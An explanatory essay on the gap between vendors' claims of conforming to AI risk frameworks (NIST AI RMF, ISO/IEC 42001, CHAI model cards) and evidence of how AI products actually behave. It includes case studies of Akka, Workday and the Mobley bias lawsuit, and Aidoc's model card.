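# AI Risk Framework Claims and Measured System Behaviour

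## What risk frameworks ask for, and what they leave open

An AI risk framework is a published set of practices for finding, measuring and reducing the harm an AI system might cause. Organisations that build or use AI follow these frameworks to organise their own work, and companies that sell AI cite them to customers. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce.

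A vendor selling an AI product to a bank or hospital might describe it in a brochure or contract as "aligned with the NIST AI RMF". Such a statement is a framework claim. "Aligned" here means only that something fits the framework, not that a model's goals are aligned, which is what AI researchers usually mean by the word. The buyer wants to know, for example, how often the product makes mistakes and whether it will work as well on the buyer's records as it did on the vendor's. The claim alone doesn't answer either question. Because of how NIST wrote the framework, a vendor could honestly make the claim about a product that works badly.

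### The text of the AI RMF

Part 1 of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combined measure of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be, then lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The system should be valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job and keeps doing it. It should be safe, and secure enough to withstand attacks and mishaps. Outsiders should be able to learn how its makers built it and who is accountable for it, and users should be able to understand how it works and what its output means. It should also protect privacy and be fair, which includes keeping harmful bias in check. NIST calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base for the other characteristics.

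NIST takes many of its definitions from international standards, and they are general by design. Reliability, for instance, is the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and in given conditions. Others have to specify the requirements, the time and the conditions. NIST is slightly more specific about accuracy. It mentions measuring false positive and false negative rates, and says every accuracy figure should come with a realistic test set and details of the method. It sets no target rate, and leaves the choice of metrics and of "the precise threshold values for those metrics" to human judgment.

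The second part is the Core, which is what vendors usually mean when they say they follow the framework. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. GOVERN covers policies, roles and organisational culture. MAP covers working out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. MEASURE covers testing and monitoring, and MANAGE covers what the organisation does about the risks, which can include deciding not to deploy. Each function is divided into categories and then subcategories, 72 in all (19 under GOVERN, 18 under MAP, 22 under MEASURE and 13 under MANAGE). A subcategory describes, in a sentence or two, how things stand once the organisation has done the work. About half call for the organisation to document something.

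One subcategory, GOVERN 6.1, reads in part, "Policies and procedures are in place that address AI risks" arising from third parties, including the risk of infringing intellectual property. A vendor that builds its product on another company's model could meet this wording with a careful procedure for vetting suppliers, or with a two-page policy that nobody has opened since a manager signed it.

The subcategory MEASURE 2.3 looks more promising to the buyer. It calls for performance or assurance criteria to be "measured qualitatively or quantitatively and demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", and for the organisation to document the measures. This is a sensible request because it ties the test to the setting where people will use the system. But suppose two vendors sell software that flags fraudulent invoices, and each tests its product on a realistic sample. One product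 catches 95 frauds in 100 and the other catches 60. If both vendors document their results, then on the face of the text both have done what MEASURE 2.3 calls for.

None of the 72 subcategories sets a number that a system has to reach. The closest is MEASURE 2.6, which calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is the risk that remains after the organisation has taken its precautions, and risk tolerance is the amount of risk it is ready to bear. A system can fail this test, but under MAP 1.5 the organisation determines its own tolerance. A vendor that accepts one serious error in a hundred uses can satisfy MEASURE 2.6 with a system that a vendor with a tolerance of one in ten thousand would have to withdraw. NIST points out that the developer's risk metrics may not match those of the organisation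 that deploys the system, and that the developer may not be open about which metrics it used.

A vendor that carried out all 22 subcategories of MEASURE would have documented test sets, results from realistic conditions, a written account of where those results stop applying, and a record of how the system behaves in production. People other than the front-line developers would have taken part in regular assessments, though they could still be the vendor's own employees. NIST calls the activities that produce such material TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), and wants the results to come with measures of uncertainty and comparisons to benchmarks. This material is behavioural evidence, meaning observations of what a system does, made by a stated method. It would be useful to a buyer, but a buyer cannot tell from the words "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" whether the vendor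 has it.

### Why conformance is hard to define

Conformance means following a framework or standard, whether or not anyone has checked. It is unclear which actions would count as conformance with the AI RMF, so the problem arises before any checking.

This is partly because the framework is voluntary, as NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, makes clear. An organisation can adopt it without registering with NIST or reporting to it, and there is no official certification.

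Voluntary rules can still be definite, but NIST also lets users choose which parts of its framework to apply. It writes that some organizations "may choose to select from among the categories and subcategories", while others may apply them all. NIST sets no minimum, so a vendor that has written policies under GOVERN and done very little under MEASURE has used the framework, and so has one that has worked through all 72 items. NIST also writes that AI systems should be tested before deployment and regularly in operation, so a vendor with no tests seems to violate the spirit of the document. But if that vendor claims to be aligned with the framework, the text contains no rule that a third party could use to show otherwise.

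NIST says that the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist". Its companion Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory, and NIST tells readers that they may borrow as many or as few of these as apply to them. This is good advice for running a risk programme because it discourages box-ticking, but it makes claims harder to verify. An assessor needs a list of items and a criterion for each. Without them, two competent assessors can look at the same company, reach opposite conclusions, and have no way to tell which of them is wrong.

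NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so it sets no threshold for judging whether a measured result is acceptable. NIST encourages organisations to write profiles, which adapt the framework's Core to a particular use such as hiring, but the online edition describes these as based on the requirements, risk tolerance and resources of the organisation using the framework. A vendor that claims to follow a profile has therefore narrowed the subject matter but still chooses its own threshold.

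### Why NIST wrote it this way

These omissions follow from the framework's purpose. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to produce a voluntary framework, and NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) states the aim of making it flexible enough for organisations of every size, in any sector and for any use case. A document that broad could hardly set numerical limits. An error rate that is acceptable in a film recommender would be unacceptable in a system that reads mammograms, and a firm of six people could not run the testing programme of a large bank. NIST therefore tells organisations to follow their sector's existing criteria, and to define a reasonable risk tolerance themselves where there are none.

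Thresholds would also have been hard to define, even for an agency that wanted to set them. In 2023 NIST saw no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness across different uses of AI, and it warned that organisations can oversimplify or game the measures they do have. It also wrote that using the AI RMF alone would not bring about the accountability and incentives on which risk management depends, and that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some settings where nobody has worked out what level of risk is tolerable.

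So the design suits the framework's purpose, which was to help organisations think about their own risks. But the buyer in the example wants to use the framework as evidence about a product, and the flexibility that made it useful to the vendor makes it weak evidence.

### The revision

NIST had planned a formal review of the framework no later than 2028, but in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 the White House told the agency to revise it and, as NIST reports, to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In the Core, the obvious candidates for deletion are the GOVERN 3 category, whose heading includes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and MAP 1.2, which mentions demographic diversity. MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental impact of training models, might also be removed, though it does not use the word "climate".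 Deleting all of these would not change the features described above, but NIST may change more than the White House asked for.

As of early December 2026, NIST appears not to have issued a draft of the revised framework. Over the summer its pages described the revision as in progress, and NIST said it would update the Playbook only after the framework itself. It did release a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure on 7 April 2026, and on 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about evaluation, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the agency now writes in place of "AI". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last changed in September 2026, still lists the AI RMF under its old name. Version 1.0 is therefore still the version a vendor can align with. A contract that mentions the framework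 would do well to give the version number, since NIST will raise the first digit for a major revision and the second for a minor one.

### Standards for organisations and standards for products

Some documents in this field do allow a definite yes or no on compliance. The one that vendors most often set beside the AI RMF is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, which sets out how an organisation should run its processes. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a comparison by a technical programme manager, describes it as the first international standard to specify requirements for managing AI in this way. It follows the same plan-do-check-act cycle as older ISO standards for quality and information security. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The organisation must carry out a risk assessment, and also an impact assessment for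 systems that could seriously affect people. Accredited bodies can certify an organisation against the standard, typically for three years with yearly surveillance audits.

Because ISO/IEC 42001 consists of requirements, an auditor can find that an organisation has not met one, which gives buyers something the AI RMF does not. But the audit is of the organisation, not its products. According to Dhiman, the standard governs the organisation's processes rather than the market placement of any specific system, and it leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. A certified company can sell a poor product, provided it manages the product as the standard requires. Well-run companies may sell fewer poor products, but that hypothesis needs its own data, and NIST left the evaluation of its framework's effects to future work.

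A product standard can instead set requirements for measured behaviour. The 2013 edition of ISO 15197, which covers the blood-glucose meters that people with diabetes use at home, requires at least 95 per cent of a meter's readings to fall within 15 milligrams per decilitre of a reference measurement when blood glucose is below 100, and within 15 per cent of the reference at 100 or above. An assessor has to test blood samples with the meter and compare its readings with the reference measurements, so even a well-managed manufacturer can fail. Conformance shows how the meter behaves, at least under test conditions, so the assessor checks nearly what the buyer wants to know.

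Neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets measured limits on performance, and adding a few numbers mostly wouldn't change that. A meter does one thing, and its readings can be compared with a laboratory value, while "AI system" covers everything from a spam filter to an agent that writes software. Measured limits become possible once someone has specified the task, the setting and the kind of error that matters.

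Guidance for a single sector can go some way in that direction. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, publishes voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in health care. Vendors of clinical software can cite its guidance to hospitals much as other vendors cite NIST's framework.

### A ladder of claims

Vendors support their framework claims in different ways, and it is not always clear from their brochures which one they used. It helps to sort the claims by who checked them, what they looked at, and whether anyone ran the system.

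| Claim | Who checks | What they check | Does anyone run the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared | The vendor | Its own practices, on its own reading of the framework | Perhaps, but the claim does not show it |
| Mapped by crosswalk | Whoever drew up the table | Whether items in one document correspond to items in another | No |
| Attested | An outside assessor | Whether the vendor's account of its practices matches stated criteria | Usually not |
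| Certified | A certification body | Whether an organisation or a product meets a standard's requirements | As a rule, not for a management system; yes for a product standard with a measured limit |
| Tested | The vendor, the buyer or a third party | What the system does on defined inputs or in use | Yes |

The claim "Aligned with the NIST AI RMF", with no further detail, is a self-declaration, the lowest level of assurance. It means the vendor has read the framework, compared it with its own practices, and judged the match satisfactory.

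A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another, or to a company's own controls. NIST publishes some and invites others to contribute more; in a fact sheet, NIST (2025) presents them as a way to align the AI RMF with other frameworks and with international standards. They save work for a company that has to answer to several frameworks. For example, the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) pairs items of the AI RMF with entries in a separate catalogue of controls and labels each pair with a relation such as "intersects with" or "subset of". These labels can show that two items overlap only in part, which a simple tick cannot. Still, the mapping only compares one text with another. Dhiman complains that crosswalks tend to flatten real differences, for instance that ISO/IEC 42001 is about an organisation's management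 system while the European Union's AI Act is about particular systems and their uses. A vendor that holds certificate X and uses a crosswalk to claim that it meets framework Y may, without noticing, be making a claim about something the certificate does not cover.

Attestation is the first type of claim to involve an outsider. An assessor signs a statement that the vendor's account of its practices matches stated criteria, and risks its reputation if the account is false. How much assurance this gives depends on the criteria. The AI RMF supplies none that an assessor could apply as they stand, so somebody has to write them. Certification avoids this problem because it is based on a standard that has its own requirements. Dhiman lists the AI RMF as guidance without certification, so a vendor that advertises "NIST AI RMF certification" must be referring to another body's scheme, and the buyer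 should ask which body runs it.

Only the top rung requires the system to run. The ladder ranks claims by how close the check comes to the product's behaviour, not by how independent the checker is. A tested claim is therefore not always better than a certified one, since a vendor can test its own product on easy cases and report the best of several attempts, while a certification body may have spent days going through a company's records. A buyer would like both a test of behaviour and an independent checker, as in external validation, where someone tests the system on data or at sites that its developer did not use.

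A single vendor can also make claims at several levels at once. It might hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the company, declare that its whole product line aligns with the AI RMF, and have test results for last year's version of one product. All three claims can be true and appear together in a brochure, but only the test results concern the behaviour of something the buyer might install, and only if the vendor has not changed the product since.

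## How a framework becomes a vendor's claim

To make a framework claim, a company's compliance team usually decides what the claim will cover, matches the framework to the company's own controls, and gathers the policies behind those controls. An assessor may then look at a sample of them before the company publishes the result. Even when everyone involved is honest and competent, the published claim can contain almost nothing about how the product behaves.

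In the earlier example, one vendor's software catches 60 of every 100 invoice frauds and a rival's catches 95. Both vendors want to advertise that they follow the AI RMF.

The vendor first chooses the scope of the claim, which could cover a single product or the company's whole programme for governing AI. Covering the programme is more economical because one assessment serves everything the company sells, but the claim is then no longer tied to a particular product and version. The invoice checker becomes one of perhaps thirty systems under the programme.

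The team then makes a crosswalk, a table that lists subcategories of the framework in one column, the matching controls in the next, and a status for each in the third. A control is a safeguard or routine that the company has committed to, such as testing each model before release. The status column leaves out the test results, so it lists both the figure of 60 in 100 and the rival's 95 as "implemented".

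The team then collects the policies it has and writes the ones it lacks. Each policy has to suit all thirty systems, so it is general. It can require a realistic test and name the manager who signs off, but it won't record that the invoice checker's test set had no handwritten invoices.

If the vendor wants outside confirmation, it chooses and pays an assessor, who reads the policies, interviews staff and checks some records to see whether staff follow the policies. The assessor might examine the files for five of thirty systems. If the invoice checker is one of the five, the assessor will see the 60 per cent figure, and may be the only outsider who ever does. But the vendor tested the product and documented the result, which is what the assessor has to establish.

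The last step is publication. An assessor's full report would normally describe the scope, the criteria and any exceptions, but a press release omits most of that, so both vendors publish the same sentence on their websites.

### Akka's 14 controls

Akka, a US company, makes a platform that other companies use to build and run AI agents. In *NIST SP AI 100-1 NIST AI Risk Management Framework Compliance Attestation*, its security chief, Nash (2026), declares that Akka is "fully aligned" with version 1.0 of the AI RMF as of 20 April 2026. The only signature is from Akka's own officer, so the document is a self-declaration despite its title. Nash bases the conclusion mainly on Akka's implementation of all 14 of the framework's controls, each with low residual risk.

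The AI RMF has 72 subcategories, not 14 controls, and NIST doesn't call any of the subcategories a control. Akka's 14 controls could still cover more than a fifth of the framework, because one control can cover several subcategories. For example, Nash describes vetting outside AI components and model providers, a practice that bears on about six subcategories across GOVERN, MAP and MANAGE. If each control did as much, 14 would be enough for the whole framework.

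Akka's counts for other documents confirm that the number means little by itself.

| Document | Controls in Akka's count | Items in the document |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | 14 | 72 subcategories |
| NIST AI 600-1, the profile for generative AI | 53 | 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 98 | 38 controls in an annex, plus the requirements in the main clauses |

Akka has far fewer controls than the AI RMF has subcategories, but far more than ISO lists in its annex. These totals depend on how finely somebody divided each text into entries for a compliance catalogue, and a coarse division would be just as easy to make as a fine one.

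The better objection is that an outsider can't check the coverage. Nash describes 19 practices under the four functions, but does not list the 14 controls or show which subcategories each one covers. The description doesn't mention retiring AI systems safely (GOVERN 1.7) or environmental impact (MEASURE 2.12). Akka may well deal with both, and NIST would allow it to skip either. But if a company can choose its items and also define the controls that cover them, it is hard to see what "fully" adds to "aligned".

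Nash does report that Akka's AI features go through adversarial tests and benchmarks "against defined acceptance criteria" before release, and that alerts go off when performance in use falls below set thresholds. The declaration gives none of the criteria, thresholds or results. Akka may have the behavioural evidence a buyer would want, but the buyer would have to ask for it. Even then, the results could only partly show how an agent built on the platform would behave, because that also depends on the model and instructions the customer chooses.

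Akka issued a second declaration the same day, *NIST AI 600-1 Attestation* (2026), about NIST's profile for generative AI. It relies openly on crosswalks, counting most of the 53 controls as satisfied through Akka's compliance with other frameworks, among them the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. A buyer who traces one of these controls back to the AI RMF arrives at Nash's declaration, which Akka wrote itself. The independent evidence Akka lists covers information security. It consists of a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines security controls over a period, and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Nash's declaration describes Akka's security system only as "ISO 27001-aligned", while the second document calls the company certified. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a company can be aligned with the standard without holding a certificate.

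The crosswalk also contains errors. Akka cites Article 29 of the AI Act for the labelling of AI-generated content, and Articles 28 and 30 for duties of disclosure. In the Act as adopted, those three articles concern the authorities and bodies that handle conformity assessment, and the labelling and disclosure duties are in Article 50. These errors have no bearing on how Akka's software behaves, but they suggest that nobody checked this part of the mapping against the adopted Act before Akka published it.

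### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

A company seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification starts by writing a scope statement, which sets out the parts of the organisation and the AI activities its management system covers. A buyer should read this statement first, because a certificate for the team that develops a vendor's hiring software, for example, would not cover a chatbot that another division bought.

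The company then assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, and compares them with the 38 in the standard's annex. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls and gives the reason for including or excluding each one. Two certified companies can therefore have different sets of controls. The statement is more informative than the certificate, though companies often share it only on request.

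An outside certification body audits in two stages. In the first, its auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready for the second. They then interview staff and sample records to check whether the management system works as the documents describe. They might choose one AI feature and ask for its impact assessment, its test report and evidence that someone approved its release. The company must correct any serious failure to meet a requirement before it can get the certificate. Later surveillance visits cover only part of the management system, and the company needs a new full audit when the certificate expires.

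ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. It covers what auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. This should make certificates from different bodies more comparable.

### What Workday's assessors looked at

Workday sells software for managing staff and finances, including tools that employers use to sort job applications. On 12 June 2025, Workday (2025) announced that Schellman had certified the company under ISO/IEC 42001 and that Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, had attested that it was aligned with the AI RMF. In the headline, Workday calls both "Top AI Certifications", although the second is an attestation.

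The announcement is fairly clear that the two firms assessed Workday's "AI governance program". Coalfire's representative said that Workday had explained the programme's design and backed this up with documentation and evidence of its risk practices. That goes well beyond Akka's declaration, because an outsider asked to see proof. But Workday's announcement does not describe the criteria that Coalfire applied.

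Workday's wording is looser when it tells customers what to conclude. In the announcement, it promises them "unparalleled confidence in the company's AI development practices", which is still a claim about practices. In a longer post, Workday wrote that Coalfire had evaluated its "AI processes", and then that the evaluations "validate our commitment to the highest standards of responsible AI, including fairness testing". Read strictly, this means the assessors validated a commitment, but a hurried human-resources manager could easily take it to mean that an independent firm had found the hiring tools to be fair. Workday's *Responsible AI Practices* page, which describes the programme, has nearly the same sentence but doesn't mention fairness testing.

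According to the same page, Workday requires fairness testing for AI features based on their level of risk. Its developers may use synthetic data or aggregate samples of outputs, depending on what is available. Where Workday itself deploys a feature, its staff should consider using real outputs. An assessor could confirm that the developers had fully followed this procedure without learning how the tool scores real applicants at any employer.

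Like Workday, Dayforce announces an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AI RMF attestation together, in *Trustworthy AI* (February 2026). Both companies sell human-resources software, which suggests that the pairing has spread within one industry. Dayforce also says that independent auditors examine its high-risk models for bias and fairness. A buyer might learn more from those audits than from the certificate or the attestation, but the article doesn't give their results.

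### Mobley v. Workday

When Workday announced the two awards, it was already defending a lawsuit over its hiring tools. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. The case has become the best-known US test of whether a vendor can be liable when other companies' use of its AI discriminates. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

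According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a federal court in California dismissed the original complaint in January 2024. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in the amended complaint but let the disparate impact claims proceed. A practice has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on a protected group. Lin found it plausible that the software was screening Mobley out for something other than his qualifications, given the number and timing of his rejections (one came within an hour of an application) and the allegation of biased training data. She had to decide only whether the claims were plausible, because a court takes the allegations as true at that stage.

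On 16 May 2025, less than four weeks before Workday's announcement, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed Mobley and four other plaintiffs over 40 to notify people who might have the same age claim. For this purpose, she accepted that the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants was a common policy they could challenge. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had earlier supported Mobley, but that in April President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Trump's order did not end private suits. In July 2025 Lin extended the group to include applicants scored or screened by tools from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired.

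On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that Workday must face claims under California law even where the applicant and the job were in other states, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also kept a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

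The proxy claim helps explain why the two sides often seem to address different questions. Workday's defence is that its technology looks only at qualifications, and a Workday datasheet for HiredScore customers states that gender and race never enter the scores and that the makers also remove correlated features. This describes the tool's design, but a disparate-impact claim is about its results, and an apparently harmless feature can carry information about a protected trait. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race. Only the scores could show whether HiredScore's makers found all the correlated features.

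On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), they allege that Workday's hiring tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so reproduces old biases. Workday disputes this. The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that its recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, a year in which employers made more than 27 million offers through it. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. Because rejection is the normal outcome for everyone, the plaintiffs need to show that similarly qualified groups fare differently, and the article reports no measured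 difference from their motion.

Workday answered on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. In the first, it opposes the class, which it says would include millions of applicants at hundreds of employers over six years, and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two companies built the three features the plaintiffs challenge, that the features learned from different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. In the second, it asks Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for the great majority of them, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them.

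In the November filings, Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged had no ages in them, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is right, the case has gone on for more than three years without data from which anyone could calculate an age disparity. Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join a lawsuit about being rejected will mostly report rejections from everywhere. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

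The only measurement of a challenged tool is unrelated to the attestation. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises an analysis by Secretariat, an outside firm, of the tool, which grades applicants from A to D on how well they match a job. Secretariat compared outcomes using impact ratios, which divide one group's rate of favourable outcomes by the rate of the most favoured group. If 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men got an A, the ratio for women would be 0.75. A ratio well below 1 is a reason to look further. Secretariat found "no evidence of disparate impact".

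Unlike the two awards, this is evidence about behaviour, but its scope is narrow. Secretariat used six months of applications, up to February 2026, for Workday's own jobs around New York City, and only the five job profiles with the most applicants. It left out people who had not given their race or gender. The summary does not mention age or disability, which are central to the lawsuit. Workday warns that outcomes may differ for other jobs, applicants and configurations.

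That warning is consistent with Workday's argument in court that the features and the customers differ too much for a single class. If Workday is right, an employer can't learn much about a tool's effect on its own applicants from the attestation of Workday's internal governance programme or from the existence of the lawsuit. Either could exist whether the tools are biased or fair, because nobody had to measure a disparity to produce them.

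### Why a buyer might still want such a claim

Framework claims are still useful despite these problems, because a buyer can't test everything. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If each examined Workday's governance separately, they would mostly repeat one another's work, and many would do it badly. One assessment by a competent outsider is cheaper for everybody, and a shared framework lets buyers compare suppliers under the same headings.

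The work behind a claim can also be useful in itself. A company can't assess the risks of its AI systems until it knows which ones it has. Nash says Akka's registry lists each system's purpose, the people it may affect, its level of risk and the owner assigned to answer for it. Dayforce writes that its auditor forced it to be clear about roles, decision points and evidence. Both companies are praising themselves, but the benefit is easy to believe. If the invoice checker starts missing frauds after an update, a customer is better off with a vendor that has a named person in charge of the system.

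It is less clear how much this helps an employer choose between vendors. Workday and Dayforce hold the same pair of awards, so an employer has to compare them on something else. The awards are more useful for ruling out a supplier that can't produce an inventory or say who owns a product. An employer with forty software products to review and time to test three could reasonably use them this way. It should still test a tool that ranks job applicants, whatever awards the vendor holds.

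## Health care and the CHAI guidance

NIST wrote its framework for every industry, which is one reason it set no measured limits. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) writes only for health care, so it could be more specific. Its best-known document is more specific in one respect, because it has spaces for a product's test results, which a vendor can't honestly fill in by describing a policy. But CHAI doesn't say how good the results must be, and its plan for independent laboratories to test products seems to have stalled.

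### CHAI's members and principles

Clinicians founded CHAI, but its director of strategy and policy calls it "industry-led" and says three-quarters of its 5,000 members define themselves as industry (Orr-Ewing, 2025). The members also include more than 200 health systems, such as Mayo Clinic and Stanford Medicine, and more than 100 professional bodies or patient groups.

Vendors therefore help to write the guidance that they later cite. This helps because they know which tests are practical and what information they can release. But a coalition that includes vendors would probably struggle to agree on a minimum score that some members' products would fail.

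CHAI has five principles of responsible AI: usefulness, fairness, safety, transparency, and security and privacy. Most of them overlap with NIST's characteristics of a trustworthy system. Usefulness is the main addition. In a hospital, a model might accurately predict that a patient is getting worse and still be no help, because the nurses have already noticed.

CHAI's Responsible AI Guide applies the principles to each stage of a system's life. *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* (Vigeant, Tam and colleagues, JMIR AI, 2026) describes the guide as a draft that gives more detail on development and evaluation than on monitoring after deployment. A buyer would learn about as much from a vendor's claim to follow the guide as from a claim to follow the AI RMF. CHAI's model card is more informative because each card describes a single product.

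### The Applied Model Card, field by field

A model card is a short structured document that states a system's intended use, performance, limits and risks. CHAI unveiled its version, the Applied Model Card, in October 2024, and people often compare it to a nutrition label. In the draft documentation, CHAI (2024) asks the product's developer to fill in the card. The developer is usually the vendor, but it can be a hospital that built its own tool.

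| Part of the card | What the developer enters | Does CHAI ask for a measured result? |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Name, developer, contact, version, release stage and date, regulatory approval, summary | Only in the summary, which should mention key performance metrics |
| Uses and directions | Intended use and workflow, users, target patients, settings to avoid | No |
| Warnings | Known risks, limitations and biases; level of clinical risk | No |
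| AI system facts | Outputs, type of model, data, bias mitigation, maintenance, security accreditations | No, though it asks for the demographic make-up of the data |
| Transparency information | Funding, third parties, people consulted on the design | No |
| Key metrics | A goal, result, interpretation, test type, data description and validation process for each of three areas | Yes |
| Resources | Evaluations, clinical trials, publications, reimbursement, patient consent | Only through the studies cited |

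Many of the prose fields are useful. The version number ties the card to a particular release, which a claim about a company's whole AI programme can't do. CHAI recommends a new card after a structural change, such as a switch to a different foundation model (the general-purpose model a product runs on), and tells hospitals to ask for an updated card every year. The developer should state under uses and directions whether the product is meant to inform, augment or replace clinical management, and whether a human has to be involved.

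The warnings depend more on the developer's candour. They also depend on how much it has tested, since a vendor that has tested little will know of few risks and can honestly submit a short list. In the maintenance field, the developer describes how and how often it monitors the product, but not what it finds. Under security and compliance, CHAI gives SOC 2, ISO and NIST as examples of what a developer might list, so a framework claim can appear on the label.

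The card's key metrics section goes beyond the AI RMF. For usefulness, fairness and safety, the developer names a metric, gives a quantitative result and explains how it got the result. CHAI's instructions cover performance on data from the same source as the training data and on data from elsewhere. If the two invoice checkers in the earlier example were medical products, their cards would show 60 and 95 instead of both showing "implemented".

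The developer chooses which metrics to report, and CHAI sets no minimum for any of them. A vendor of software that looks for pneumonia on X-rays could report that the software catches 94 per cent of cases without mentioning how many healthy patients it flags.

The developer also labels each test as internal, external, local or prospective. CHAI defines an external test as one that uses data from a different population, regardless of who runs it, so a vendor can conduct an external test of its own product using another hospital's records. CHAI's instructions list the party that conducted the external testing among the relevant details, and a buyer should look for that name before relying on the label.

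Completing the card is voluntary, and the instructions don't provide for anyone to check the entries. CHAI says the card does not replace validation by an independent evaluator, though a developer may add an evaluator's findings. On the ladder of claims, a completed card can therefore contain a tested claim, but often only the vendor vouches for it.

### The registry and Aidoc's entry

In March 2025, CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025) announced a public registry of model cards, built with the technology company Avanade. Thirty-six organisations backed the cards, including Kaiser Permanente, Cleveland Clinic and a range of AI vendors. CHAI wanted to spare hospital committees from comparing products using slide decks and marketing material. That June, Elion, which runs an online marketplace for health technology, began showing abridged cards on some vendors' profiles.

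Vendors submit CHAI's *Applied Model Card* through an interactive form on its registry page. CHAI uses one published entry as its completed example, Aidoc's *BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH)*. The product analyses head CT scans and notifies specialists of suspected bleeding so they can review those scans sooner.

Aidoc's entry makes clear that the software is for adults only and that the preview images in its notifications are for information, not diagnosis. The descriptive fields, from contact details to compatibility with electronic records, contain no accuracy figure. For regulatory approval, Aidoc attaches its 510(k) summary, a document from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) process for clearing devices similar to ones already on the market.

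A study of the software's behaviour supported that clearance. According to Innolitics' *K221240*, a page in a database of FDA decisions, the study used 220 cases from five US sites. It measured the software's sensitivity (the share of bleeds it flagged), its specificity (the share of scans without a bleed that it left unflagged) and the time it took to send a notification. These measurements are much better evidence than a framework claim. But the study was retrospective (it used scans from past patients), so it could not show whether the notifications led doctors to treat anyone sooner.

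Aidoc needed only three to four hours to complete the card because it could draw on its FDA documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*. The card therefore put existing evidence in a convenient form rather than adding new evidence. A vendor whose product never went to the FDA might not have such documents, and would then have to run the tests before it could report the results.

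Fierce Healthcare also describes how Aidoc filled in some of the other fields. Aidoc trained the model on scans from 2015 to 2022, taken at varied hospitals in the United States and central Europe. It checked the data by age and gender, but noted that the image files do not record race or ethnicity. It rated the clinical risk "low". This is defensible, since specialists still read every scan, but the rating is Aidoc's own. A hospital might worry more about bleeds the software misses if its radiologists start to leave unflagged scans until last.

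### The laboratory plan

CHAI had planned for independent laboratories to do the checking that the card leaves out. On 18 October 2024, CHAI (2024) announced a draft scheme for certifying them, based on ISO 17025, the main international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. A laboratory would have to disclose any conflict of interest with the developers whose models it tested, and would report its results on model cards. CHAI expected to have the certification process ready by the end of April 2025.

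In an editorial that December, Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, and Keith Woeltje argued that the plan was unworkable. They granted that a national network "seems compelling" but said it was about as feasible as "building a sandcastle on the beach during a category five hurricane", Fierce Healthcare reported.

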